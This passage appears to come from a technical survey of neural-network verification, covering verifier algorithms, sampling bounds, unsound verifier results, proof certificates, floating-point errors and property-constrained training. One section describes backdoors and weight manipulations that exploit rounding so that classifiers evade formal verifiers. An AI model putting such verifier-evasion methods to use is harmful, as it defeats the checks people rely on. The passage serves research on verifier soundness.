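TwoSafe is sound but can fail to reach an answer even with unlimited time. Its linear program replaces the condition conf(x) > τ with the requirement that the top class's score exceed every other score by a minimum margin, which is a weaker condition when there are three or more classes. For example, the scores (ln 3, 0, 0) meet the program's condition for τ = 75%, although the confidence is only 60%. Suppose two neighbouring inputs have such scores for different classes. They don't violate the property, because their confidence is below τ, but the program has a solution for any region that contains both. TwoSafe would keep splitting regions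 without ever proving the property.

### Splitting on differences with SABRE

SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, verifies a bound on how much one score may change between inputs within distance ε of each other. It starts with RaVeN, a verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024) that tracks differences with linear expressions. If RaVeN's bound is too loose and the pair of inputs it reports is not a real violation, SABRE selects a neuron and splits the problem by which copy of the network gives that neuron the higher input.

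In the small network, one such split gives the exact answer. If d₁ ≥ d₂, the second neuron's output difference lies between 0 and d₁ − d₂, so the score difference lies between d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁. If d₁ ≤ d₂, the same two limits apply in reverse order. Both limits are always between −0.2 and 0.2. Splitting on whether the neuron is on or off in the first copy is less effective. The score difference can still appear as low as −0.3 in both cases, because the neuron remains unstable in the second copy. Splitting on the neuron in the second copy as well gives the exact answer, but takes four cases instead of two.

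SABRE chooses which neuron to split by using the dual of its linear program, a related problem that expresses the bound as a sum with separate terms for each neuron. These terms let it estimate how much each split would improve the bound without solving a new program for every candidate.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The image classifiers recognized handwritten digits (one fully connected network and one convolutional network), CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The table gives the problems that RaVeN solved in one pass and the additional problems that each kind of splitting solved. For on/off splitting, it gives results for two ways of choosing which neuron to split.

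| Network | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by on/off splitting | Added by SABRE | Unsolved after SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 or 9 | 67 | 121 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 or 27 | 54 | 71 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 or 8 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 or 31 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 or 23 | 33 | 75 |
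| Total | | 817 | 115 | 93 or 98 | 204 | 498 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 problems, or 39%. The choice of neurons affected this result, since SABRE added only 116 problems instead of 204 when it split on differences at randomly chosen neurons.

On CIFAR-10, on/off splitting did better overall, but the result depended on the distance between the inputs. At ε = 1/256, both versions of on/off splitting solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5. At ε = 3/256, the on/off versions solved 4 each and SABRE solved 8. When the inputs are very close, the bounds on the differences are already narrow, so splitting them gains little. Fukuda and colleagues also found more unstable neurons in the CIFAR-10 network than in the other convolutional ones. They suggest combining the two kinds of split in future work.

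Such a combination could also address SABRE's incompleteness. Consider a network with one input between −1 and 1,

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which simply returns x. If x is 0.1 higher in the first copy, the score is also exactly 0.1 higher. SABRE's split establishes that the first ReLU's output rises by 0 to 0.1 and that the second's falls by 0 to 0.1. Since the network subtracts the second output, the score could apparently rise by 0.2. No further split on differences can remove this error, because the signs of both differences are already known. Only splitting on whether the ReLUs are on or off would show that the two outputs cannot both change by the full 0.1.

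### The largest networks so far

The largest network in these experiments is SABRE's convolutional digit classifier, with 9,518 neurons, but its guarantees cover little of the input space. In the image problems, the inputs must stay close to a given image, within at most 12/256 per pixel for the digits and CIFAR-10. The property limits how much one score can change and does not directly constrain the predicted class. Even in such small regions, many neurons can switch on or off. When Fukuda and colleagues varied all pixels for the fully connected digit classifier, an average of 406 of the 2,068 ReLUs in the two copies were unstable.

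TwoSafe's result for a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs covers the full input box and concerns the predicted class. VHAGaR, the exact method of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, had already produced a result of this kind for a larger network, finding the smallest sufficient margin over all images for a digit classifier with 2,077 neurons. Athavale and colleagues compared TwoSafe only with their own 2024 method, so their experiments do not show whether TwoSafe is faster than VHAGaR on the same network.

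Verifiers for one-input properties handle much larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch and bound, to prove a competition property of an image classifier with about 95 MB of weights (roughly 24 million weights at four bytes each). The proof needed no splitting. When splitting is necessary, α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, and memory becomes the limit. The verifier stores the relaxation's adjustable slopes for every neuron in every case. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, these slopes took up about 1.5 GB.

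## What do sampling and formal proof each leave open?

Running a network takes far less time and memory than proving something about it, so developers can test networks that are much too large for any verifier. If a developer checks n inputs drawn at random, or n random pairs of inputs for a two-input property, and finds no violation, that result limits how common violations can be.

Let p be the share of violations in the distribution from which the developer draws. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss them with probability

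(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p were 3/n or more, this probability would be at most e⁻³, which is just under 5%. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. For n = 10,000, the bound is 0.03%, regardless of the network's size. But a detector that rates a million inputs a day could violate the property up to 300 times a day.

The bound also says nothing about inputs that an adversary picks. Consider a modified version of the small network with a narrow defect:

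f(x) − 200·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99)

Like the original, it classifies inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5 as positive, but near the corner (1, 1) its score drops to 0. The misclassified inputs form a triangle that covers about 1/80,000 of the unit square, and 10,000 uniform draws have an 88% chance of missing it. The bound of 0.03% is then correct, but an attacker who knows about the triangle can always succeed by submitting (1, 1).

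### Rare failures among realistic inputs

Sampling also requires a choice of distribution. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator of realistic inputs, as Fijalkow and Gupta do. Its generator is a probabilistic program, which builds an input through a hierarchy of random choices. The probabilities of these choices are fitted to examples, and experts can write their knowledge of the subject into the program's structure. In the paper's experiment, the program produces handwritten characters in 50 classes.

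A character's local risk is the share of its slightly perturbed versions that the network puts in a different class from the original. This risk is estimated for each character, and the cumulative robustness curve shows, for each t, the proportion of characters whose estimated risk is at most t. At t = 0, this is the share of characters that are locally robust in the usual sense. At higher values of t, a character can have some counterexamples and still be counted.

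Simple sampling cannot measure a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, because no counterexample would turn up in a feasible number of draws. Multi-level splitting estimates such small risks in stages. It starts with 200 random perturbations of a character and keeps the 20 with the smallest margins. It copies these to get back to 200, then moves the copies at random without letting any margin rise above the largest of those 20. It repeats this until the perturbations cross the decision boundary. Since each round keeps one perturbation in ten, needing 15 rounds indicates a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵.

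Splitting took over 100 seconds per character, so Li and colleagues used it for only some characters. For the others, they measured the mean and standard deviation of the margin over 200 perturbations and treated the margin as normally distributed. If the mean is six standard deviations above zero, for example, about one perturbation in a billion changes the class. They then corrected these estimates using a regression on the characters measured both ways. The table gives the estimated share of characters with a local risk of at most t, with the standard deviation over 30 runs in brackets.

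| Method | Characters per run | Time | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sampling | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | no estimate | no estimate |
| Splitting only | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| Combined method | 800, with splitting for 60 | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

The combined method varies least from run to run, but it may still be inaccurate. At t = 10⁻¹⁵, its average is 2.9 percentage points below that of splitting alone, a gap of about three standard errors. At least one of the two is therefore probably slightly biased, although Li and colleagues treat all three methods as unbiased.

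The word "certifying" in the title is also too strong for the combined method. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that an average over enough independent samples is very likely to be close to the true value. Estimating a rate to within ε with 95% confidence takes about 1.84/ε² samples, or some 18,400 for an error of one percentage point, so 800 characters are far too few for that precision. The inequality also accounts only for the random choice of characters, not for errors in the regression.

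For about a quarter of the characters, more than one perturbation in 10¹⁵ changes the class. Random noise would practically never produce such a perturbation, but an attacker can search for one.

### When an attack finds nothing

Developers can search in the same way by running a gradient-based attack, like VHAGaR's, from many random starting points. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested how much such a search can miss in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 chosen inputs, each within a permitted distance of an ordinary input, and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran two strong attacks, one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

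The counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. For one network, perturbations of up to 0.5 were allowed, but the counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 from inputs that the network classified correctly. Errors may be easier to find in networks trained in the ordinary way. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove robustness, but it is some evidence of it, particularly if nobody had a reason to hide errors in the network.

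### Errors in verifiers and proofs that others can check

Zhou and colleagues planted the counterexamples to test verifiers. A verifier that returns "holds" for one of these 206 problems must be wrong, even if no attack can find the counterexample. Three well-known verifiers failed the test. In one configuration, α,β-CROWN returned "holds" for all ten problems from two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace small windows of an image by their averages. The cause was a software library that was written as if neighbouring windows always sit edge to edge. NeuralSAT used the same library and made the same ten errors, so comparing the two verifiers would have appeared to confirm the false proofs. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

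A 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs. Its developers suspect a problem with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. In that year's verification competition, Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark for which no participant found a counterexample, but these proofs later turned out to be unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark in which every property is false.

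Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, so proving that one is free of bugs is usually impractical. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the verifier supplies a proof certificate and a much simpler program checks it. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such certificates to the verifier Marabou.

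The certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. In each final case, every ReLU that matters is fixed as on or off, and the remaining linear constraints contradict one another. Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of these constraints gives an obviously false statement, so the verifier only needs to record the weights.

For example, the tree needs two cases to certify that the small network satisfies f(x) ≤ 2.5. If the second neuron is on, the score is 2x₁, and a violation would require 2x₁ − 2.5 > 0. Adding this to twice the constraint 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 gives the contradiction −0.5 > 0. If the neuron is off, a violation would require x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 > 0. Adding the constraints 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 gives the same contradiction. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the sums are correct.

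Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 properties that Marabou had proved for ACAS Xu networks. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original proof. Of more than 1.46 million final cases, 77 failed the check, spread over 16 properties. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed that all 77 cases were contradictory, each in under 20 seconds. Marabou had therefore reached the right conclusions despite errors in some of its reasoning.

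These certificates did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, and several of its faster techniques had to be switched off. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the certificates' size is another limitation because it depends heavily on the number of splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses this problem.

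The checker can also contain bugs. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) aimed for a checker that is proven correct, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that one now exists. The 2025 paper also notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack proof certificates.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Even a correct certificate of this kind assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after B = 16,777,216 is B + 2. Consider this version of the small network:

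ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + B) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − B

In exact arithmetic, the two B's cancel and the score is always f(x). At (0.6, 0.1), the score should be 1.2, which makes the class positive. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the first neuron's output, B + 0.7, rounds to B. If the computer then subtracts B before adding the second neuron's 0.5, the score is 0.5. If it adds the 0.5 first, the 0.5 is also lost to rounding and the score is 0. The class is negative in both cases, even though every proof about f remains valid in exact arithmetic.

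Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove local robustness, found the perturbation that came closest to changing the class, and then varied its pixels by tiny random amounts. They tried 64 images with each of five ways of computing the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a permitted perturbation that changed the class despite the proof. Of those 82 cases, 32 came from the fastest graphics processor method, which also rounds less accurately.

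CROWN, an approximate verifier, did not prove robustness for any of the darkened digit images, because its bounds were too loose. This raised the possibility that loose bounds protect a verifier from rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this for a certifier that accepts an input only if

margin > L · ε,

where the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change anywhere in the input space. Researchers had formally proved the certifier's code correct, and it used exact arithmetic. Murray still found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only for perturbations smaller than about 0.000002. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no false certificates for test images.

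An adversary who controls the weights can remove this protection. Murray added a constant of a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the example with B. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier accepted 9,549 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a permitted perturbation that changed the class. The same manipulation led to at least 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

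Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to hide much larger changes in behavior. They built backdoors into a digit classifier by adding neurons that detect how the computer performs its additions and can make the network give wrong answers. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had an accuracy of 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten, with the same graphics processor and software. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the backdoor triggered by a change in numerical precision and the hardest to detect of those triggered by the order of additions. That last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but a different order of additions could trigger it.

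Verifiers can account for rounding if the way the network will run is known. Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding can move the margin and requires the input's margin to exceed L · ε by at least that much. For the digit classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, this reduced the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR-10, the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although additional measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 27.52%. Running the networks in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated both drops. The method assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover some shortcuts used by specialised hardware. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program used in the experiments is unverified.

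General software verifiers can analyse the network's actual code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 problems. Without special models of mathematical library functions, CBMC gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 problems, running out of time or memory on the other 750. According to Murray, the networks in this benchmark had at most 170,000 parameters.

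Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that a final rounding step can remove all numerical error. Szász and colleagues conclude that soundness in practice will require strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations. A developer who wants to rely on a proof should therefore specify the number format, software and hardware it holds for.

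### From features to real behavior

Proofs about a security classifier usually cover only the last step, after another program has turned a web page or file into a list of numbers. An error in that program can let an attacker evade a classifier that satisfies every required property. The choice of input space, discussed earlier, doesn't help if the extracted features misrepresent the page or file.

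Even accurate features may not change in the way the property assumes. Monotonicity in a feature compares inputs that agree in all other features, but a single edit to a page can alter several at once. Suppose that in the small network, adding harmless content raises x₂ and lowers x₁, because x₁ measures the proportion of suspicious code. An input could then move from (0.5, 0.2), which scores 1, to (0.4, 0.5), which scores 0.9, and escape detection. The proof that the small network is monotone in both features is correct but does not apply to this attack. To cover it, developers would have to describe which combinations of feature changes an edit can produce and verify a property for the resulting pairs of inputs before and after an edit.

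### Guarantees for more capable AI systems

Researchers disagree about whether formal proofs could also make far more capable AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides an auditable proof. Co-author Clark Barrett also worked on Reluplex and on Marabou's proof certificates. The paper states that this guarantee is relative to the world model, much as the proof for a malware detector is relative to the detector's features.

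Andrew Dickson made this dependence his main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model precisely enough. Defenders of the proposal can reply that an explicit model can be inspected, criticised and made conservative, whereas the assumptions behind a test result go unstated. This is an advantage, but the model may still be inaccurate.

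The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone has to verify the network itself. Size is one obstacle, since the networks verified so far are small by the standards of advanced AI. Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification has reached models with billions of parameters, but it only shows that a classification stays the same near a given input. Stating the property is a harder problem, because nobody has a formula for "the system never gives dangerous advice" comparable to the one for "the score never falls when this feature rises".

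Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems* suggests using AI to help produce ordinary programs, with proofs that they meet human requirements, instead of verifying the network itself. People would not need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a simple checker could confirm it, as with Marabou's certificates. This could work for tasks with precise requirements, such as controlling access to a machine. For open-ended advice or decisions in a poorly understood environment, the lack of a specification would remain a problem even if the proof were easy to check.

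## Why is training for a global property a different problem from checking it?

A verifier starts from finished weights θ and tries to settle one statement about them:

for every x and x′, F_θ satisfies φ at x and x′.

In model synthesis, the trainer has to find weights that make the classifier satisfy the global property and fit the data. A verifier can stop once it finds a counterexample, but the trainer still has to find better weights. The counterexample rules out only the current weights and any others that fail on the same pair of inputs. A proof applies only to the weights that were checked, so the verifier has to start again after the next change.

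### What a penalty can detect

Let the adjustable weight of the small network now multiply the second neuron's output instead of x₂:

f_w(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + w·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The score must never decrease as x₂ increases on the unit square. This property holds exactly when w ≤ 1. At w = 1.5 and x₁ = 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score from 2.5 to 2.25.

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A verifier's answer provides no such direction, because a small change in w almost never alters it. The answer is "violated" at w = 1.001, at w = 1.5 and at w = 50. The size of the violation does change with w. Between (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), the score drops by 0.5·(w − 1), and a trainer can add this drop to the loss as a penalty whenever it is positive.

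Suppose the loss on the training data alone is (w − 1.5)², so the data fit best at w = 1.5. If the trainer adds λ times the drop to this loss, the best w is 1.5 − λ/4 for λ up to 2, and exactly 1 for any larger λ. With λ = 1, training would end at w = 1.25, where the property still fails. If the trainer instead adds λ times the square of the drop, the best w is 1 + 1/(2 + λ/2). This is 1.019 for λ = 100 and stays above 1 however large λ is, so the property still fails.

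The choice of input pairs matters even more. If the trainer computes the penalty only at pairs with x₁ < x₂, perhaps because all the training examples lie there, the second neuron is off at every such pair. The penalty is then zero for every w and has no effect on training.

In this example, one well-chosen pair is enough, because any w that prevents a drop between (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) satisfies the property everywhere. In a larger network, each of infinitely many pairs can constrain the weights differently, and correcting one violation can cause another. Suppose the first neuron's output also has an adjustable weight, currently 1, and the score must never exceed 2.5. The network meets this bound at w = 1.5. Raising the first neuron's weight to 1.5 makes the score monotone again, but it also raises the score at (1, 1) from 2 to 3, which breaks the bound.

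Running a complete verifier after every change would catch such errors but take too long. TwoSafe took 6,355 seconds for one of its ACAS Xu proofs, so a thousand checks of that length would take about 74 days. The trainer must also avoid trivial solutions, such as setting both weights to zero.

### The complexity of choosing weights

Deciding whether given weights make a ReLU network monotone is coNP-complete, so a violation always has a short certificate. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains why this short-certificate argument fails when the weights are unknown. With fixed weights, each neuron multiplies its inputs by known constants, so all the conditions for a given on/off pattern are linear. When the weights are unknown, a neuron in a later layer multiplies its own unknown weight by a value that depends on other unknown weights, so the conditions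 become polynomial. For example, if two successive neurons share a weight w, requiring an output of 2 for the input 1 means that w² = 2. The solution, √2, has infinitely many digits, so it can't be written down as a certificate in the usual way.

The class for such problems is ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. A problem is in ∃ℝ if it reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

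Ordinary training, with no required property, is already complete for this class. The yes-or-no version of the problem is whether some weights bring the total error on a data set below a threshold. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved completeness for two-layer networks with no nonlinearity but an arbitrary pattern of connections. They conjectured that the same holds when every neuron is connected to all neurons in the next layer. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved this for ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs, so the difficulty does not come from an unusual architecture. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) extends the analysis to other activation functions. For some of these, it is unclear whether any algorithm can always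 decide the question, according to Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*.

Wurm shows that the difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns together. For networks without a nonlinearity, the usual verification problems take polynomial time. But if each weight of such a network may lie anywhere in a narrow interval, deciding whether some choice of weights and input leads to a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete.

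Synthesis must also find some weights for which the property holds at every input. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows how combining "some weights" with "every input" affects complexity. It proves that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, while finding weights that make the classifier locally robust at a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if it would be in NP for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP.

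The proof uses a logical formula with two groups of variables. The first group represents the weights and the second represents the inputs, so finding robust weights means choosing values for the first group that work for all values of the second. Marro and Lombardi restrict the inputs to finite precision and use a separate test to determine which weights are permitted. Without this test, a constant classifier would always be a solution. As printed, their definition accepts any weights that fail the test, so it presumably says "implies" where it should say "and". They do not require the classifier to be accurate.

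Marro and Lombardi see this asymmetry as a possible reason why researchers have repeatedly broken new defences against adversarial examples. These failures are consistent with their theorem, but a worst-case result cannot show that the asymmetry caused them.

None of these results gives the exact complexity of the model synthesis problem. Ordinary training is the special case with no required properties, so synthesis is at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ. For ReLU networks with linear conditions and a squared-error loss, synthesis can be written as "there are real weights such that for all real inputs …" followed by polynomial conditions. This places it no higher than the second level of the real hierarchy, one step above ∃ℝ. Wurm's initial classification puts a related problem, repairing a network that has failed certification, at the same level. Whether synthesis has higher complexity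 than ordinary training remains open.

Developers routinely train accurate networks even though the training problem is ∃ℝ-complete. Worst-case complexity also does not explain this success, which is possible because developers rarely need the best possible weights and a slightly higher loss does little harm. A global property is either true or false, so nearly satisfying it is not enough. For example, at w = 1.019, the loss of f_w is close to its lowest admissible value, but the property is false.

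### From logical formulas to penalties

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system that automatically turns logical requirements into penalties, where a penalty of zero means that the requirement is met. For example, F(x) ≤ F(x′) can become max(0, F(x) − F(x′)). The system adds the penalties for "A and B", since the sum is zero only if both are, and multiplies them for "A or B", since the product is zero if either is. (Flinkow and colleagues swap these two rules, apparently by mistake.) The resulting penalty has gradients, so ordinary training can reduce it.

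Other systems use fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. The rules for combining these values affect what the network can learn. If the truth value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, then raising B from 0.6 to 0.9 while A is at 0.2 changes nothing, so training doesn't improve B until A's value reaches B's. Flinkow and colleagues cite a proof that no such logic has every desirable property.

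The penalty still has to be computed at particular inputs. Flinkow and colleagues describe the usual procedure as two nested steps. The inner step follows the network's gradients to search for the input with the highest penalty, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary loss. Earlier tools searched only near training examples. Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework can search any box of inputs that the property describes, for example all situations in which an intruding aircraft is dangerously near. It can therefore search inputs that a penalty computed only where x₁ < x₂ leaves out. But the framework covers only properties of one input, and the search may miss the worst violation, so a penalty of zero does not prove that the property holds.

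### Counterexamples after training

Chen and colleagues trained networks with ordinary training and with DL2's penalties, then searched for violations of their security properties using a gradient-based attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. Each network had two layers of 200 to 500 ReLUs. The table counts only the DL2 networks trained for a single property, each tested against that property.

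| Detector | Properties violated by the ordinary network | DL2 networks that violated their own property | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, DL2 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 99.9% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Twitter spam accounts | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 91.8% | 89.9–92.2% |
| Twitter spam URLs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 97.9% | 97.2–97.9% |
| Total | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | | |

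In the three remaining cases, the attack found no counterexample, but this does not prove that the property holds. Two other DL2 networks, trained for all properties of their data set at once, failed eight of nine tests. High accuracy evidently does not guarantee these properties, and training with penalties rarely achieved them.

The comparison puts DL2 at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues trained these networks for local versions of the properties, with penalties computed near training examples, and then tested the global versions. The failures are therefore due more to computing penalties in too few places than to any weakness in the translation from logic to loss. The properties also cover all real vectors, including impossible ones such as a page with a negative number of web workers, so some of the counterexamples may be inputs that no real page or account could produce. Including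 impossible inputs can also make a property much stricter. For example, if x₁ and x₂ could be any real numbers, f_w would be monotone in x₂ only for w ≤ 0, because the first neuron could then be off while the second is on.

In the tests, a classifier could also satisfy a property by ignoring useful information. One cryptojacking detector, a set of decision trees constrained only to be monotone, also had the high-confidence property because it never used the one low-cost feature. The same approach would lower detection of spam URLs, since trees that used only the high-cost features detected 79.9% of malicious URLs, compared with 99.0% for trees that used all features. A linear spam-account detector with nonnegative weights satisfied the small-neighbourhood property but detected only 70.1% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for unconstrained trees.

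### Penalties that amount to proofs

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, computed the penalty from a relaxation instead of from sampled inputs. Their tool, also called ART, bounds the network's outputs over a whole box of inputs and penalises the worst output within those bounds, so a penalty of zero proves that the property holds throughout the box.

For f_w, training with a penalty works if the bounds are suitable. Bounding the difference between two copies of the network directly shows that raising x₂ by t lowers the score by at most (w − 1)·t. Since x₂ can rise by at most 1, the penalty is max(0, w − 1). It is zero exactly when the property holds, and its gradient moves any w above 1 towards 1. Looser bounds can make this approach fail. With a separate interval for each neuron in each copy of the network, the bound on the drop is 2 + |w|. Minimising this bound would move w to 0,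 even if the data fit better at w = 1, and would still never prove the property.

ART reduces this error by splitting the boxes with the largest penalties during training. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a car's radar system that must report, rather than ignore, objects ahead that are stationary or approaching. Over the whole range of speeds and angles, interval bounds allow the "ignore" score to exceed the "report" score by up to 11.875. Halving both ranges gives four boxes, and the largest excess allowed in any of them is 9.125, so some of the original penalty came from the approximation. Training then reduced the penalty to zero after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes.

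Lin and colleagues report that ART's penalty reached zero on ACAS Xu, although Chen and colleagues write that it never did in ART's experiments. ART produced provably correct versions of all 36 ACAS Xu networks that had violated their safety properties, and of the nine that had not. Training took about 69 seconds per network. Without splitting, ART succeeded for 34 of the 36 and eight of the nine. The penalty did stay above zero in a second experiment, with a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. There, ART proved 481 of 500 properties, each covering the inputs around one data point. The ACAS Xu properties cover larger regions but concern one input at a time, so these results do not show that ART would succeed with monotonicity or stability.

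The accuracy lost through ART's training is unusually easy to measure on the nine networks that were already safe. The original ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues used the original networks' predictions as the correct labels. The nine originals therefore had 100% accuracy by definition. ART's versions agreed with them on 96.25% of test inputs on average. The original weights met all the safety properties with no loss of accuracy, so the loss of 3.75 percentage points must come from the training, which had to find weights that ART's bounds could prove safe.

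Lin and colleagues also retrained eight ACAS Xu networks on individual points, using either 5,000 samples from the regions the properties cover or all the counterexamples a verifier found. In most cases, neither method produced a network that satisfied the properties, and both sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. Violations at these points only added a penalty to the training loss, so training could leave a small violation in place if doing so lowered the loss on the data.

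### Two goals in one loss

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, met the same difficulty with two-input properties. Their trainer searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property, adds the size of the violation to the loss, and increases the weight of this penalty while the violation persists. They report that accuracy and the property often conflict, so this stage usually ends with small violations. A final stage ignores the training data and makes small changes to the network's weights until a solver can prove that no violation remains, and this succeeded for every network in their experiments.

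Some of the conflict comes from the data. In one set of experiments, Francobaldi and colleagues required a network to be monotone while it learned the function x + α·sin(ωx). This function decreases in places whenever α·ω is greater than 1, which was true of eight of their nine tasks. No training method can make a monotone network fit such data exactly.

In another experiment, networks had to recognise handwritten zeros, with a guaranteed limit on how much their scores could change between any two slightly different images. An unconstrained network classified 99.6% of 1,000 images correctly. Networks with the guarantee averaged 98.8% accuracy when it covered pixel changes of up to 0.01, and 95.9% when it covered changes of up to 0.1. Between those two limits, the share of images with a correct and provably robust answer fell from 97.6% to 90.6%. Only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a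 classifier that always answers "not a zero" would be correct and provably robust for about 90% of images. The networks trained for the larger changes did no better by this measure, although they were more accurate on unaltered images.

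## How does training on counterexamples produce a verified classifier?

In counterexample-guided training, a trainer proposes weights and a verifier searches for a violation of the property. If the verifier finds one, the trainer changes the weights to remove it, and the process repeats until the verifier proves the property. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced this scheme in 2006 for writing programs and called it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Chen and colleagues applied it to model synthesis, but their classifier is a collection of logic rules, not a neural network, and most of their method depends on the classifier having that form.

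### A classifier made of rules

Chen and colleagues call their classifier a logic ensemble. Each rule has a list of conditions and a value. One rule in their cryptojacking example is

WebAssembly < 0.5 and web workers < 1.5 → −1.99.

This rule adds −1.99 to the score of every page that does not use WebAssembly and runs at most one web worker. It does not change the score of any other page. A page's total score is the sum of the values of all rules whose conditions it meets. Training can adjust both the thresholds and the values.

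A decision tree is a special case of a logic ensemble. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds a value. Each leaf corresponds to one rule, and exactly one rule per tree applies to any input. In a general logic ensemble, several rules or none can apply to an input, so the same number of rules can represent more functions.

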